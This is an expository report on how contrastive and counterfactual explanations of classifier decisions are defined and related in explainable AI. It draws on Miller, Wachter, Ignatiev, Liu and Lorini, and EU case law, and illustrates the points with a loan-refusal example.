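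The three methods also differ in how closely their answers match the classifier's behaviour. Wachter's group and Dhurandhar's group test altered inputs on the classifier itself, and Dhurandhar's group reports that every pertinent negative it tested did change the class. A foil tree's rules describe the tree, so where the tree disagrees with the classifier, a person could meet every rule and still not get the foil. Wachter's group had already criticised simple local models in general because they may be accurate for the case in question and badly wrong for others. But a rule covers a range of values, whereas an altered input is a single example. The rule "savings of £10,000 or more" gives Nora a threshold that she would otherwise have to guess from one altered application.

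### The counterfactual route in European law

In 2017 Wachter's group read the GDPR as requiring only general information about how an automated system works. The word "explanation" appears once in the regulation, in a non-binding introductory passage. The group nevertheless urged companies to give counterfactual explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not.

The Austrian phone contract case tested what the law requires. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed the customer's credit, told her the score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused because it thought the company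 had told her enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

She went to another court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the list included other people, she might have been able to look for a case like Ben's.

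The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, according to its press release, that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Simply communicating an algorithm is not enough. The Court said it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how different data would have changed the result. It thus presented counterfactual information as one suitable way to make a decision intelligible, but did not require it. One legal commentary, Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, goes further, suggesting that such information may be sufficient in cases like credit scoring.

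A single nearest change might still fall short of what the Court described. If the lender told Nora only that she would have been referred with £10,000 in savings, she would not learn that it had also used her missed payments. The Court's wording is broader than the definition by Wachter's group because it refers to the extent to which a variation would matter, without requiring the smallest one. An explanation under that wording could include the fact that raising her income to £40,000 would have changed nothing, which an explanation of the nearest change leaves out.

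The Court also addressed trade secrets, one of the obstacles that had led Wachter's group to counterfactual explanations. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court's interpretation binds other national courts facing the same issue, but the Court left the Austrian court to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell the customer.

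## Formal definitions of how the two notions relate, 2018 to 2026

By the end of 2018, researchers in explainable AI had several methods for producing explanations but no agreed account of how contrastive and counterfactual explanations are related. Over the following years, computer scientists wrote definitions precise enough to settle parts of the question by proof. Miller and those who built on his work used structural causal models, which represent causal relationships as equations. Others treated a classifier as a logical formula and asked which features guarantee its output and which could change it.

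### Miller's two questions as equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. In a model of Nora's application, her circumstances fix her missed payments, savings and income, and a single equation, the lender's rule, gives the outcome. To find out what would have happened if she had missed two payments, we set missed payments to 2, leave everything else alone and recompute the outcome. The formula [X ← y]ψ is a counterfactual conditional, meaning that ψ would be true if we set X to y. Anyone with the model can work out whether the conditional is true.

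Miller expresses both of his questions in these terms. He uses a single situation for "Why P rather than Q?", assuming, like Ylikoski, that P and Q exclude each other, and two situations for "Why P but Q?", such as Nora's application and Ben's. This distinction matches an earlier classification by Van Bouwel and Weber, who separated contrasts within one object from contrasts between two objects or between one object at two times.

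The second question also covers cases that "rather than" does not fit. Someone may ask why two very different applications had the same outcome. Or the lender may have changed its rule, so that it now refuses an application it would have referred last year. Under Miller's definition, the explanation then includes the change in the equation. A counterfactual explanation that only alters the applicant's data cannot include this change.

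### What counts as a contrastive cause

Miller starts from a definition of causes by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of values is an actual cause of an event if (1) the values and the event are both actual, (2) changing those values, perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the event, and (3) no smaller set of values meets the first two conditions. Nora's three missed payments and her low savings are each an actual cause of her refusal. Her income is not, because changing it would not have prevented the refusal, and adding it to a set that already contains one of the other two would make that set larger than necessary.

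A contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. Both halves concern the same variables X, first with their actual values x and then with hypothetical values y. The pair is a contrastive cause of a fact and a foil if it meets five conditions:

1. X = x is an actual cause of the fact, or part of one.
2. The foil is not true.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is an actual cause of the foil, or part of one.
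4. The two halves have no value in common. This is Miller's version of Lipton's Difference Condition.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

Miller's example is an image that his arthropod classifier labels a bee rather than a fly. In his simplified model, bees have six legs, a stinger, five compound eyes and four wings. Flies have the same number of legs and eyes, but no stinger and only two wings. The classifier outputs "unknown" for any combination not on its list.

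The stinger is a cause of the label "bee", because without it the classifier would have answered "unknown". The label is not "fly", so the second condition holds. In a hypothetical image with no stinger and two wings, the label would be "fly", and the missing stinger would be one of its causes. The two values differ, and no larger set qualifies, because the stinger is a complete cause by itself. The pair ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ is therefore a contrastive cause, as is ⟨four wings, two wings⟩ by the same reasoning. Having six legs is also a cause of the label "bee", but flies have six legs too, so this cause fails the fourth condition.

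Miller uses this example against Temple's reduction of contrastive questions to "P and not-Q". If we know only how many wings the animal has, we can't give all the causes of the label "bee", but we can still explain why the label is "bee" rather than "fly", since a fly would have had only two wings.

Neither pair is enough by itself to produce the foil, however. If we remove the stinger and leave the four wings, the classifier outputs "unknown". Miller therefore states a theorem that if we give every variable in a largest consistent collection of contrastive causes its hypothetical value, the foil becomes true and the fact false. Removing both the stinger and two of the wings does change the classification from bee to fly. If the theorem holds, anyone who has the complete contrastive answer can construct a counterfactual explanation that leads to the named foil.

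Nora gets different answers to the two questions. If she asks why the program refused her rather than referring her, both her missed payments and her savings qualify, since changing either would have led to referral. If she asks why it refused her but referred Ben, the second half of each pair has to come from Ben's actual application. His savings are the same as hers, so only ⟨three missed payments, one missed payment⟩ remains. Lewis, who compared what happened with a hypothetical history, disagreed with Lipton, who compared two actual ones. Miller's definitions use Lewis's comparison for the first question and Lipton's for the second.

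The conditions give an incomplete answer when Nora asks why the program refused her rather than approving her. Her income belongs in the answer, because the program approves nobody who earns £30,000. But the first condition allows only causes of the fact, and her income was not a cause of the refusal, so the definition includes only her missed payments and savings. If we change both of those, the program refers her instead of approving her, which contradicts the theorem. Miller's proof does not show that the further changes needed for the foil satisfy the first condition.

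Miller also describes an approach, taken from Lipton, that handles this question better. We assume that either P or Q had to happen, and look for ordinary causes of P under that assumption. If refusal and approval were the only possible outcomes, fewer missed payments would not have been enough to change Nora's result. The cause is then her income together with either her missed payments or her savings, as the original table of outcomes showed. Miller offers a proof that this approach always agrees with his five conditions, but in Nora's case it does not, and this approach gives her the more useful answer.

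### Faults in the definition, and two repairs

A cause explains something to a person only if it adds to what the person knows. Halpern and Pearl therefore defined explanation relative to the situations that the person considers possible, and Miller later extended their definition to pairs. For example, a classifier might answer "unknown" for an image of a spider that has lost a leg, and someone who has not counted the legs might ask why it did not answer "spider". The explanation is the pair ⟨seven legs, eight legs⟩. Miller points out that this is more informative than "seven legs" alone, because it includes what the classifier would have needed to answer "spider".

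McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, showed that the Halpern–Pearl definition of explanation, which Miller had extended, has serious faults. (By "counterfactual" they mean that the foil is hypothetical, as in "Why P rather than Q?") In one of the forest-fire stories they tested it on, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, and the person asking considers every combination of the two possible. The obvious explanations are the lightning and the match, but the definition gives no explanation, because it requires the fire to occur in every situation the person considers possible, and one of those has neither lightning nor a match.

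In another example, lightning is enough to start a fire, but a dropped match starts one only if someone has also spilled benzine. The person knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match there was benzine too. Lightning alone does not qualify as an explanation because the person already knows about it. The definition instead gives lightning combined with something irrelevant, such as lightning and no match. Miller's contrastive version does worse, because it allows "nobody dropped a match, as opposed to somebody dropping one" as an explanation of why there was a fire rather than no fire.

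The fault arises partly because the original definition dropped, for explanations, the requirement that a cause contain nothing superfluous. Without that requirement, Nora's income could be part of the answer about approval, but so could irrelevant facts.

McAreavey and Liu twice repaired Miller's definition by replacing the account of explanation it relied on. Halpern had revised his definition in 2016, so that an explanation must be enough to bring about the event in every situation the person considers possible, and must include at least part of an actual cause. The philosopher Jan Borner objected that such explanations can leave out too much. In the benzine story, the explanation under Halpern's revised definition includes the match but not the benzine, because the person could deduce that there was benzine. Borner thought this left people to puzzle out the missing part, and proposed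 omitting only what they already know for certain.

Both repairs remove the nonsensical answer about the match that nobody dropped. The version based on Halpern's revision returns the match rather than no match, and the lightning rather than no lightning, and identifies only the match as new information for the person. The version based on Borner's account gives the match and the benzine as possible explanations and the lightning as an actual one. Both versions also return the pair ⟨fire, no fire⟩, which explains the fire by citing the fire itself, though the Halpern version labels this answer trivial.

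All three contrastive definitions have the same structure. Each combines part of an explanation of the fact with part of an explanation that the foil would have had in some hypothetical situation. The two parts must give different values to the same variables and include as many variables as possible. McAreavey and Liu proved that this structure is equivalent to each of the three definitions, provided that fact and foil cannot both be true, a condition Miller's proof had assumed without stating. On this account, a contrastive explanation can be no better than the plain explanations it draws on. Lipton thought that people can sometimes explain a contrast without being able to explain the fact. The account partly allows for this, since only part of a plain explanation has to appear in the answer, but the plain explanation has to exist.

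McAreavey and Liu hoped that formal definitions would make it possible to judge the counterfactual explanations that Wachter's group had introduced. Surveys had by then identified more than 350 papers on these explanations. Changing a classifier's input is easy to describe in a structural causal model, and the altered features can count as causes of the output. McAreavey and Liu did not settle to what extent these causes are also explanations, and they noted that the rules for choosing among possible changes often have little theoretical or empirical justification.

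### Minimal reasons and minimal changes

Logicians working on explainable AI need no account of what the person knows. They ask only how the features of one input determine the output. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues define two kinds of feature set:

- An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a minimal set of feature values that suffices for the given output. As long as those values stay the same, the output stays the same, whatever happens to the other features.
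- A CXp is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output while all the other features keep their values. The group calls it a contrastive explanation.

"Minimal" here means that no feature can drop out of the set without spoiling it. One minimal set may still be larger than another.

Under the lender's original rule, Nora's refusal has a single AXp, {missed payments, savings}. With three missed payments and £2,000 in savings, the lender would refuse her whatever she earns. She has two CXps, {missed payments} and {savings}, because changing either can get her referred.

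The group proved that the two kinds of set determine each other. Each CXp is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every AXp, and each AXp is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every CXp. If a CXp shared no feature with some AXp, we could change every feature in the CXp while keeping the AXp fixed. Fixing the AXp guarantees that the output stays the same, but by definition some change to the features in the CXp alters it, so the two sets must overlap. The full result, including minimality, follows from Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

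Because of the duality, a program can compute all the AXps from the full set of CXps, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues used this to list every explanation for every case in six datasets, with classifiers built from many small decision trees. Cases averaged 1.8 AXps and 2.0 CXps on lending data, and 59.2 AXps and 66.8 CXps on German credit data. CXps outnumbered AXps on all six datasets and tended to contain fewer features, often only one. The group suggests that people may prefer CXps for this reason. But someone would still have to choose among an applicant's 67 CXps, and the definition doesn't specify which would answer her question.

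In another experiment, the group trained a classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. Changing a single pixel could change the classification of one real 6, and many of the pixels that had this effect were at the edge of the image. The program that made the fakes sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. The CXps revealed this flaw, which is hard to see in a ranking of important pixels.

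The definitions also connect with Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. A classifier of this kind has no variables between its inputs and its output, so an actual cause is a minimal set of features whose change could have prevented the output, which is the same as a CXp. The logicians' "contrastive explanation" is therefore what Miller treats as an ordinary cause, before he introduces any contrast.

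### Alice's application

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) directly compares contrastive explanations (CXps) with counterfactual explanations. In its example, Alice applies for a loan. She is employed and rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or own property, so it rejects her.

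Alice's AXp is {not male, not an owner}. Those two values guarantee rejection, whether or not she has a job and wherever she lives. She has two CXps, {not male} and {not an owner}, because changing either feature alone would get her accepted.

For the counterfactual explanation, Liu and Lorini adapt Lewis's account of counterfactual conditionals. They measure the similarity of two inputs by counting the features on which they agree. "If A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true if B holds in all the inputs most similar to the actual one in which A holds. In their notation,

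CXp(λ, c) → (t(c) ∧ (λ̄ ⇒ ¬t(c)))

Here λ is a set of the applicant's feature values, λ̄ is the same set with every value reversed, t(c) means that the decision is c, and ⇒ is the counterfactual conditional. The formula means that if λ is a CXp for decision c, then the decision was c and would have been different if every value in λ had been reversed. A CXp therefore implies a counterfactual explanation. This holds because the most similar input with those values reversed changes nothing else, and by the definition of a CXp the decision for that input is different.

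The converse fails when λ contains more than one feature. The classifier would have accepted Alice if she had been a man and owned property, but {not male, not an owner} is not a CXp, because she did not need both changes. Liu and Lorini conclude that a CXp is a counterfactual explanation in which every cited change is necessary. The two notions coincide when the explanation cites a single feature, because there is nothing superfluous to remove.

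They also use CXps to detect bias. They define a decision as biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could have altered it, and they prove that a decision is biased exactly when at least one of its CXps contains only protected features. {Not male} is such a CXp, so Alice can use it to allege that the classifier is biased. The other CXp supports a different response, which is to try to buy property.

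### What a CXp leaves out

Liu and Lorini's result depends on their assumption that every feature has just two values, so saying that Alice's gender must change also says what it must change to. But the number of payments Nora missed can take many values. {Missed payments} is a CXp for her refusal because *some* other number would have got her referred, but the set does not include that number. We cannot turn it into the conditional "If Nora had not missed exactly three payments, the program would not have refused her," because she might have missed four, and the program would still have refused her. A counterfactual explanation of the kind that Wachter's group proposed would include a number that would have got her referred.

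The usual contrastive explanation (CXp) has no specific foil. It answers "Why this output and not some other?", where any other output counts as the alternative. This is weaker than Lipton's "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is one particular outcome. Ignatiev and colleagues call the usual kind "basic" and define a "targeted" CXp for a particular alternative output. To find one, their program first lets all the features vary to reach the target. It then returns each feature in turn to its actual value if the target can still be reached. The features it cannot return make up the targeted CXp.

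When the target is approval, Nora's CXps are {missed payments, income} and {savings, income}. Income appears in both, although it was in neither of the basic CXps.

The group proved the duality only for basic CXps, and Nora's case shows why it does not extend to targeted ones. The minimal sets that share a feature with both of her targeted CXps are {missed payments, savings} and {income}. Her income guarantees that the program will not approve her, but not that it will refuse her, so {income} is not an AXp for the refusal. Targeted CXps are thus paired with the reasons why the foil did not happen, and basic CXps with the reasons why the fact did. Temple had divided the contrastive question into the same two parts. In the logic, each part has its own set of minimal reasons, and the two sets may overlap only partly.

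### A court judgment as a second ground for refusal

In all of Nora's cases so far, a single change would have prevented the refusal. Suppose the lender now also refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment for debt, regardless of the rest of the application. Nora has such a judgment and Ben does not. Both still earn £30,000.

| Applicant | Missed payments | Savings | Unpaid judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
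| Nora | 3 | £2,000 | Yes | Refusal |
| Ben | 1 | £2,000 | No | Referral |
| Nora without the judgment | 3 | £2,000 | No | Refusal |
| Nora with Ben's payment record | 1 | £2,000 | Yes | Refusal |
| Nora with more savings | 3 | £10,000 | Yes | Refusal |
| Nora without the judgment and with Ben's payment record | 1 | £2,000 | No | Referral |
| Nora without the judgment and with more savings | 3 | £10,000 | No | Referral |

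Two sets of facts now each guarantee her refusal, so the AXps are {judgment} and {missed payments, savings}. The CXps are the minimal sets that share a feature with both AXps, namely {judgment, missed payments} and {judgment, savings}.

Nora differs from Ben in two respects, the judgment and the missed payments. Whether each is a cause of her refusal depends on the definition. Hesslow required that the object would not have had the property, here being refused, without the cause. Neither difference meets this requirement, because the program would still have refused her on the other ground. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, the two differences together are an actual cause, because changing both would have prevented the refusal, but changing only one would not. McAreavey and Liu mention Halpern's suggestion to call such a set a complete cause and each of its members a cause in the everyday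 sense. In that everyday sense, the judgment and the missed payments are each a cause of Nora's refusal.

Miller gives a similar example in which a second program compares the classifier's label with one that a person has attached to the image, and passes the image if either label is "unknown". An image of a seven-legged spider with no attached label passes because both labels are "unknown". Correcting only one of them would not make the image fail, so the actual cause is the two together.

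If part of a cause is enough for an explanation, as it is in Miller's conditions, each of Nora's differences from Ben answers the question "Why did you refuse me but refer him?" She has a judgment and he has none, and she has missed three payments while he has missed one. "The program refused you and not Ben because of the judgment" would therefore be a true contrastive explanation. But if she took it as advice and paid off the debt, the program would refuse her again, because removing either difference alone doesn't change the outcome.

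The comparison is also asymmetric. Either a judgment or Nora's payment record would be enough to get Ben refused, but giving Nora only one of Ben's advantages would not get her approved. A single difference can therefore support a counterfactual conditional about the approved applicant without supporting one about the applicant who asks why she was refused.

The two kinds of explanation are still related even in this case. If Nora had matched Ben in both respects, the program would have referred her, as we would expect from Miller's theorem about the full set of contrastive causes. The contrastive answer differs from the counterfactual one only when it is partial, but people usually want partial answers.

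### Reasons compared, or cases compared

Geibinger and colleagues separated the two notions differently. Besides comparing two given cases, such as Nora's and Ben's, they considered a single case with a hypothetical foil. They arrived at two versions of the problem that can give different results.

In both versions, S describes the actual case, φ is the fact and ψ is the foil. The program searches for three statements: θ, which is true of the actual case; θ′, which replaces θ in a hypothetical case; and χ, which is true of both cases. θ and χ must guarantee φ and rule out ψ, while θ′ and χ must guarantee ψ and rule out φ. The program minimizes the total length of the three statements and breaks ties by choosing the longest χ.

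The two versions differ in how fully θ and χ must describe the actual case. In the "counterfactual contrastive explanation problem", θ and χ only have to be true of the actual case, so they can leave out any feature that the reason does not need. This version therefore compares a short reason for the fact with a short reason for the foil. In the "counterfactual difference problem", θ and χ have to describe the actual case completely, so this version compares the whole actual case with the nearest case in which the foil holds.

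The group illustrates the difference with seabirds. One classifier calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. Another calls it a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird to be explained is large and has a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The question is why it is a pelican and not a seagull.

Under the difference version, the answer is that the bird would be a seagull if it were small and had no pouch. These are the fewest changes needed, because its white body and webbed feet already fit a seagull. Under the contrastive version, the answer is that the bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and that it would be a seagull if it were small, had no pouch and had a grey wing. This answer requires an extra change to the bird, but the contrastive version minimises the length of the reasons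 rather than the number of changes, and "grey wing" is a shorter reason than "white body and webbed feet".

The court judgment also makes the two versions differ for Nora. With referral as the foil, the contrastive version needs only the judgment as its reason for the refusal, because the judgment is enough. Its reason for the hypothetical referral must include her modest income, the absence of a judgment, and either fewer missed payments or more savings. The difference version must describe Nora's whole application, so its account of the refusal also includes her missed payments and savings. The contrastive version may be clearer to someone who wants to know why the program refused her, but someone helping her reapply needs to see everything now on her file.

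Geibinger and colleagues proved that the difference version includes CXps as a special case. If S describes the case completely and the foil is simply "any other output", the features that change form a CXp of the smallest possible size. The definition also works with a specific foil, which the basic CXp lacks. The two versions disagree in the seabird example, but they changed the same features in the group's three case studies, which used decision trees for irises, wines and types of glass. The only difference there was that the contrastive version left out more of the features that stayed the same. Three case studies are too few to show how often the versions disagree.

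The difference version gives a counterfactual explanation with a named foil, under the definitions used here. The contrastive version is harder to classify because it answers "Why P rather than Q?" by setting out what distinguishes a reason for P from a reason for Q, but the Q side of that comparison is still hypothetical. Its answer about the pelican contains a true counterfactual conditional, but no one looking for the smallest change would choose it.

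### Five kinds of counterfactual explanation

Counterfactual explanations also differ from one another. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* defines nine properties that a method for producing them might have, and proves which combinations are possible. Its main example is a program that decides where to take a friend. On hot days it chooses the beach. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

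One form of explanation, which the paper calls a necessary reason, names the part of the actual input without which the decision would have been different. A global necessary reason applies to every case with the same decision. Heat is a global necessary reason for the beach, because the program never chooses the beach without it. A local necessary reason applies to a single case. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the program chooses the mountains, and any change in the temperature alone would alter that choice. The mild weather is a local necessary reason but not a global one, because the program also chooses the mountains for skiers when it is freezing.

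Local necessary reasons are more demanding than CXps because every change to the features they name must change the decision, rather than just one. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the program chooses the cinema. Hot weather would have changed the decision to the beach, so {temperature} is a CXp. But mild weather would not have changed the decision, so {temperature} is not a local necessary reason. No other set of features is one either, because each can be changed in some way that leaves the decision the same.

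This is an instance of one of the paper's impossibility results. No method can always return an answer while also taking it from the actual input and guaranteeing that *every* change to the cited features would alter the decision. The same problem affected the conditional about Nora's missed payments, which failed because she might have missed four. The problem would disappear if the lender recorded only whether an applicant had missed three or more payments, since that feature could then change in only one way. Whether an explanation counts as a necessary reason can therefore depend on how the data are coded.

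The other form, a sufficient reason, states new values that would change the decision, as when Wachter's group names a higher income. Its guarantee can also be weak or strong. On the mild day with the climber, freezing weather would have changed the decision from the mountains to the cinema. This meets the weak guarantee, which covers only this case with the new value put in. The strong guarantee requires every case with the new value to lead to a different decision. Freezing weather fails it because a skier would still go to the mountains. Another impossibility result is that no method can always return an answer while using only new values and giving the strong guarantee.

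There are three types of sufficient reason, one global and two local, which brings the total number of types to five. Nearly all existing methods produce only one of the five, a local type of sufficient reason. An earlier proposal for global explanations produces global necessary reasons. No earlier method produced the other three types.

The classification separates much that earlier definitions conflated, but it does not cover the foil. Every axiom that requires a different outcome can be satisfied by any class other than the actual one. For Nora under the original rule, savings of £10,000 satisfy even the strong guarantee, because the program refuses nobody who has that much. But with those savings she would be referred to a loan officer, which does not answer her question if she asked why she was not approved.

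## The dispute over using the two terms interchangeably, 2018 to 2026

The proofs did not settle how researchers should use the two terms. Liu and Lorini, who derived a counterfactual explanation from every CXp, observed that many people in explainable AI treated the two notions as closely related or even interchangeable. Others objected, partly over labels alone and partly over whether an explanation has to name a foil and whether it has to describe a change to the case.

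### One term for both

Karimi and others use the two terms interchangeably in a survey of algorithmic recourse, the study of how people can overturn an unfavourable automated decision. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, which proposes choosing the type of explanation according to how uncertain a classifier is. Under the heading "Counterfactual explanations", they define a contrastive explanation as one that finds the smallest changes to a case that would make the model decide differently, which is a counterfactual explanation in the sense used here.

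Their method does something slightly different. An altered input may not resemble any real case, so the group searches the classifier's training data for the nearest case with a different label:

arg min over x̃: ‖x − x̃‖₂, where the label of x̃ is not h(x)

Here x is the case in question, h(x) is the class the classifier gave it, and ‖x − x̃‖₂ is the straight-line distance between x and the other case, x̃. If Ben were in the lender's data, his application might be the nearest one with an outcome other than refusal. The method would then present it as Nora's counterfactual explanation, although Ben is a real applicant and the comparison with him answered her contrastive question. But Nora cannot name a foil in the formula, because any label except refusal satisfies it.

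State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) describe REASONX, a tool for querying decision trees that gives what they call "contrastive" explanations. These are cases similar to the one in question but with a different predicted outcome, and they show how the input should change to produce a different output. In a footnote, the researchers say they avoid the word "counterfactual" to prevent confusion with the closely related but different idea of counterfactuals in the statistical literature on causality.

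State and colleagues also credit Wachter's group with introducing contrastive explanations to explainable AI, and they reproduce the group's formula for the nearest change. Wachter's group had called these counterfactual explanations, so State and colleagues have renamed that notion rather than merged it with Lipton's. The new name avoids a clash with the meaning of "counterfactual" in statistics, but anyone who knows Lipton's work will expect a contrastive explanation to have a fact and a foil.

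*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) uses "contrastive" even more broadly, for any explanation that alters the input and observes the effect on the prediction. This includes counterfactuals, adversarial examples (small changes designed to make a classifier fail) and semi-factuals. A semi-factual describes a change that leaves the outcome the same, such as "Even if you had earned £40,000, the program would have refused you." This is true of Nora and useful to know before she asks for a pay rise, but it does not explain why she was refused rather than referred, or identify a change that would have helped her.

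### Counterfactuals as a kind of contrastive explanation

Some researchers treat counterfactual explanations as one kind of contrastive explanation. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) write of "contrastive explanations – more specifically, counterfactuals" and report that people consider them the gold standard for explaining data-driven systems. Sokol and Flach allow the contrast to be implicit ("Why class X?") or explicit ("Why class X and not Y?").

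Sokol and Flach, however, use the word "foil" differently. They describe it as a hypothetical situation set beside the actual one, and add that it tends to rest on a single factor and that a designer can build it from features a person can change. This describes an altered input, so Nora's foil could be her application with £10,000 in savings, whereas for Lipton it is her referral. Miller had tried to prevent this mix-up by keeping separate words for the two. An explanation can have a foil in Sokol and Flach's sense even if nobody has said which outcome the questioner expected.

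Stepin (2023), in *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also calls counterfactual explanations a sub-group of contrastive ones. In a classification problem, they are contrastive because they compare the actual output with an alternative, and they must meet extra requirements, such as changing as little as possible. Stepin adds that, on causal theories of contrastive explanation, a counterfactual explanation is contrastive only if it satisfies Lipton's Difference Condition.

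For Nora, "You would have been referred with £10,000 in savings" is a counterfactual explanation, but it fails the condition when she is compared with Ben, who has the same savings. On a causal theory, then, counterfactual explanations are not simply a sub-group of contrastive explanations, because some of them do not count as contrastive once the questioner has chosen a comparison.

### Reasons for keeping them apart

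Two years earlier, Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021) had distinguished the two terms more firmly in *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*. They hold that contrastive explanations justify why an algorithm's output is not different, while counterfactual explanations show how it could be changed. In their survey, a contrastive explanation has the form "The data instance is of class A and not B because …", and a counterfactual one has the form "The data instance would be of class B if …".

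An explanation that uses both patterns is called "contrastive-counterfactual". Nora might hear, "The program refused you instead of referring you, as it referred Ben, because you had missed three payments. It would have referred you if you'd had £10,000 in savings." Both sentences are true but cite different features, so the two patterns are not two ways of wording one explanation.

The survey also shows that the vocabulary was unsettled. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo had treated the two kinds of explanation as equivalent, while McGill and Klein had separated the corresponding kinds of reasoning. Fang and others had used "contrastive" for statements joined by "but", as in "all cars are polluting, but hybrid cars are not polluting". To review all this work together, the survey introduced a new word, "contfactual", for places where either term would do. It kept the two older terms for works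 that used only one of them.

Saeed and Omlin (2021) also define the two terms separately in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a survey of other surveys. But they want researchers to bring causal and non-causal explanations together in a "contfactually-driven framework", so they treat separate definitions as compatible with a common research programme. They also note that different sciences define counterfactual explanations differently.

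Other authors distinguish the two by what the explanation states. According to *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), people often conflate counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones, but counterfactual explanations give an example of the input changes needed to reach the foil. Similarly, in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024), a contrastive explanation states why the fact occurred rather than the foil, and a counterfactual explanation states which past events would have brought the foil about. Both papers include a foil in counterfactual explanations, so the presence of a foil can't be what distinguishes the two kinds in either paper.

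*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) states that the terms are "not synonymous". It connects counterfactual explanation with the view that C causes E only if intervening on C changes E while the relationship between the two stays the same. For contrastive explanation, it keeps the usual "rather than" question. It also notes that counterfactuals have a long tradition outside explanation, as statements about what would be true if something were different. This is a good reason to distinguish the terms, since "If Nora had applied on a Tuesday, the program would still have refused her" is a counterfactual conditional but explains nothing about her refusal.

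*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines contrastive and counterfactual explanations by separate questions, as this report does, but doesn't label methods consistently with those definitions. Its examples of contrastive methods include Minimal Contrastive Editing, which finds the smallest edits to a text that change a classifier's prediction. By the work's own definitions, such an edit answers the counterfactual question. The other examples fit the contrastive definition better because they adapt methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, so that the scores show what favoured one prediction over another.

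### Two classes and target classes

Buçinca and her co-authors also distinguish the two kinds of explanation, but they concede that the distinction blurs when a classifier has only two classes, because there is then only one possible foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) illustrates this with a program that decides whether someone qualifies for a loan. If the answer can only be yes or no, the foil for "yes" is "no". A medical diagnosis comes from a larger set, and any other member of that set might be the foil.

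When there are only two classes, "a different outcome" and "the foil" refer to the same class, so Zhu and colleagues' formula finds a case in the foil class without the user having to name it. If there are three or more classes, the formula may find a case whose outcome is referral when the user asked about approval.

This argument holds only if a program with two outputs leaves the questioner with one alternative, which is not always the case. State and colleagues describe a small decision tree that classifies a cup of water as "liquid" or "not liquid". The tree adds the room temperature to the number of degrees a heater adds, and classifies the water as liquid if the sum is between 0 and 100 °C. If the room is at −10 °C and the heater adds 20 degrees, the sum is 10 °C and the water is liquid.

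The two classes are "liquid" and "not liquid", and the second covers both ice and steam. The water is liquid rather than ice because the heater adds more than 10 degrees, and liquid rather than steam because it adds less than 110. A search for the smallest change that makes the water "not liquid" would turn the heater down by 10 degrees, since reaching steam means turning it up by 90. The result therefore explains why the water isn't ice, even if the person wanted to know why it isn't steam.

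*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives an everyday example of how an explanation depends on its foil. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is acceptable if the foil is that he drank nothing, but not if the foil is that he drank tea. "Because he hates tea" answers only the question about tea. The foil is only part of "not P", and Miller likewise observes that the negation of an event covers a class of foils with different explanations. Sokol and Flach raise a related problem about categories with no clear limits, such as "not-a-dog", where nobody can say what a typical animal in the category would be like.

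If the missing foil were the only difference, designers could remove that difference by letting people choose a counterfactual method's target class. Many methods already allow this. Wachter's formula has a target output, and Ignatiev and colleagues defined targeted CXps. In Stepin's dialogue system, a user asks why a case does not belong to a particular class, and the system replies with what would have put it in that class. When Nora names approval as her target, such a method includes her income in its answer, as a contrastive explanation does.

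A target class therefore removes the difference in many ordinary cases, where someone asks about one input and the expected outcome is on the program's list. It can't help with the water, because neither ice nor steam is on the list. It also doesn't supply a comparison with another input. If Nora asks why the program refused her but referred Ben, the target is referral, and the search may still return her savings, because setting a target doesn't make the search hold fixed what she and Ben have in common.

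Some contrastive questions compare groups of cases, so there is no single case to alter. Geibinger and colleagues show that their framework can compare all the situations in which φ is true and ψ is false with all those in which ψ is true and φ is false, which they call a global contrast. A regulator might ask the lender what distinguishes refused applicants from referred ones. Under the original rule, everyone in the refused group has three or more missed payments and less than £10,000 in savings. Everyone in the referred group earns under £40,000 and has either fewer than three missed payments or at least £10,000 in savings. These differences explain why some applicants are refused rather than referred, and finding them does not require changing any application.

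### "Why this route rather than that one?"

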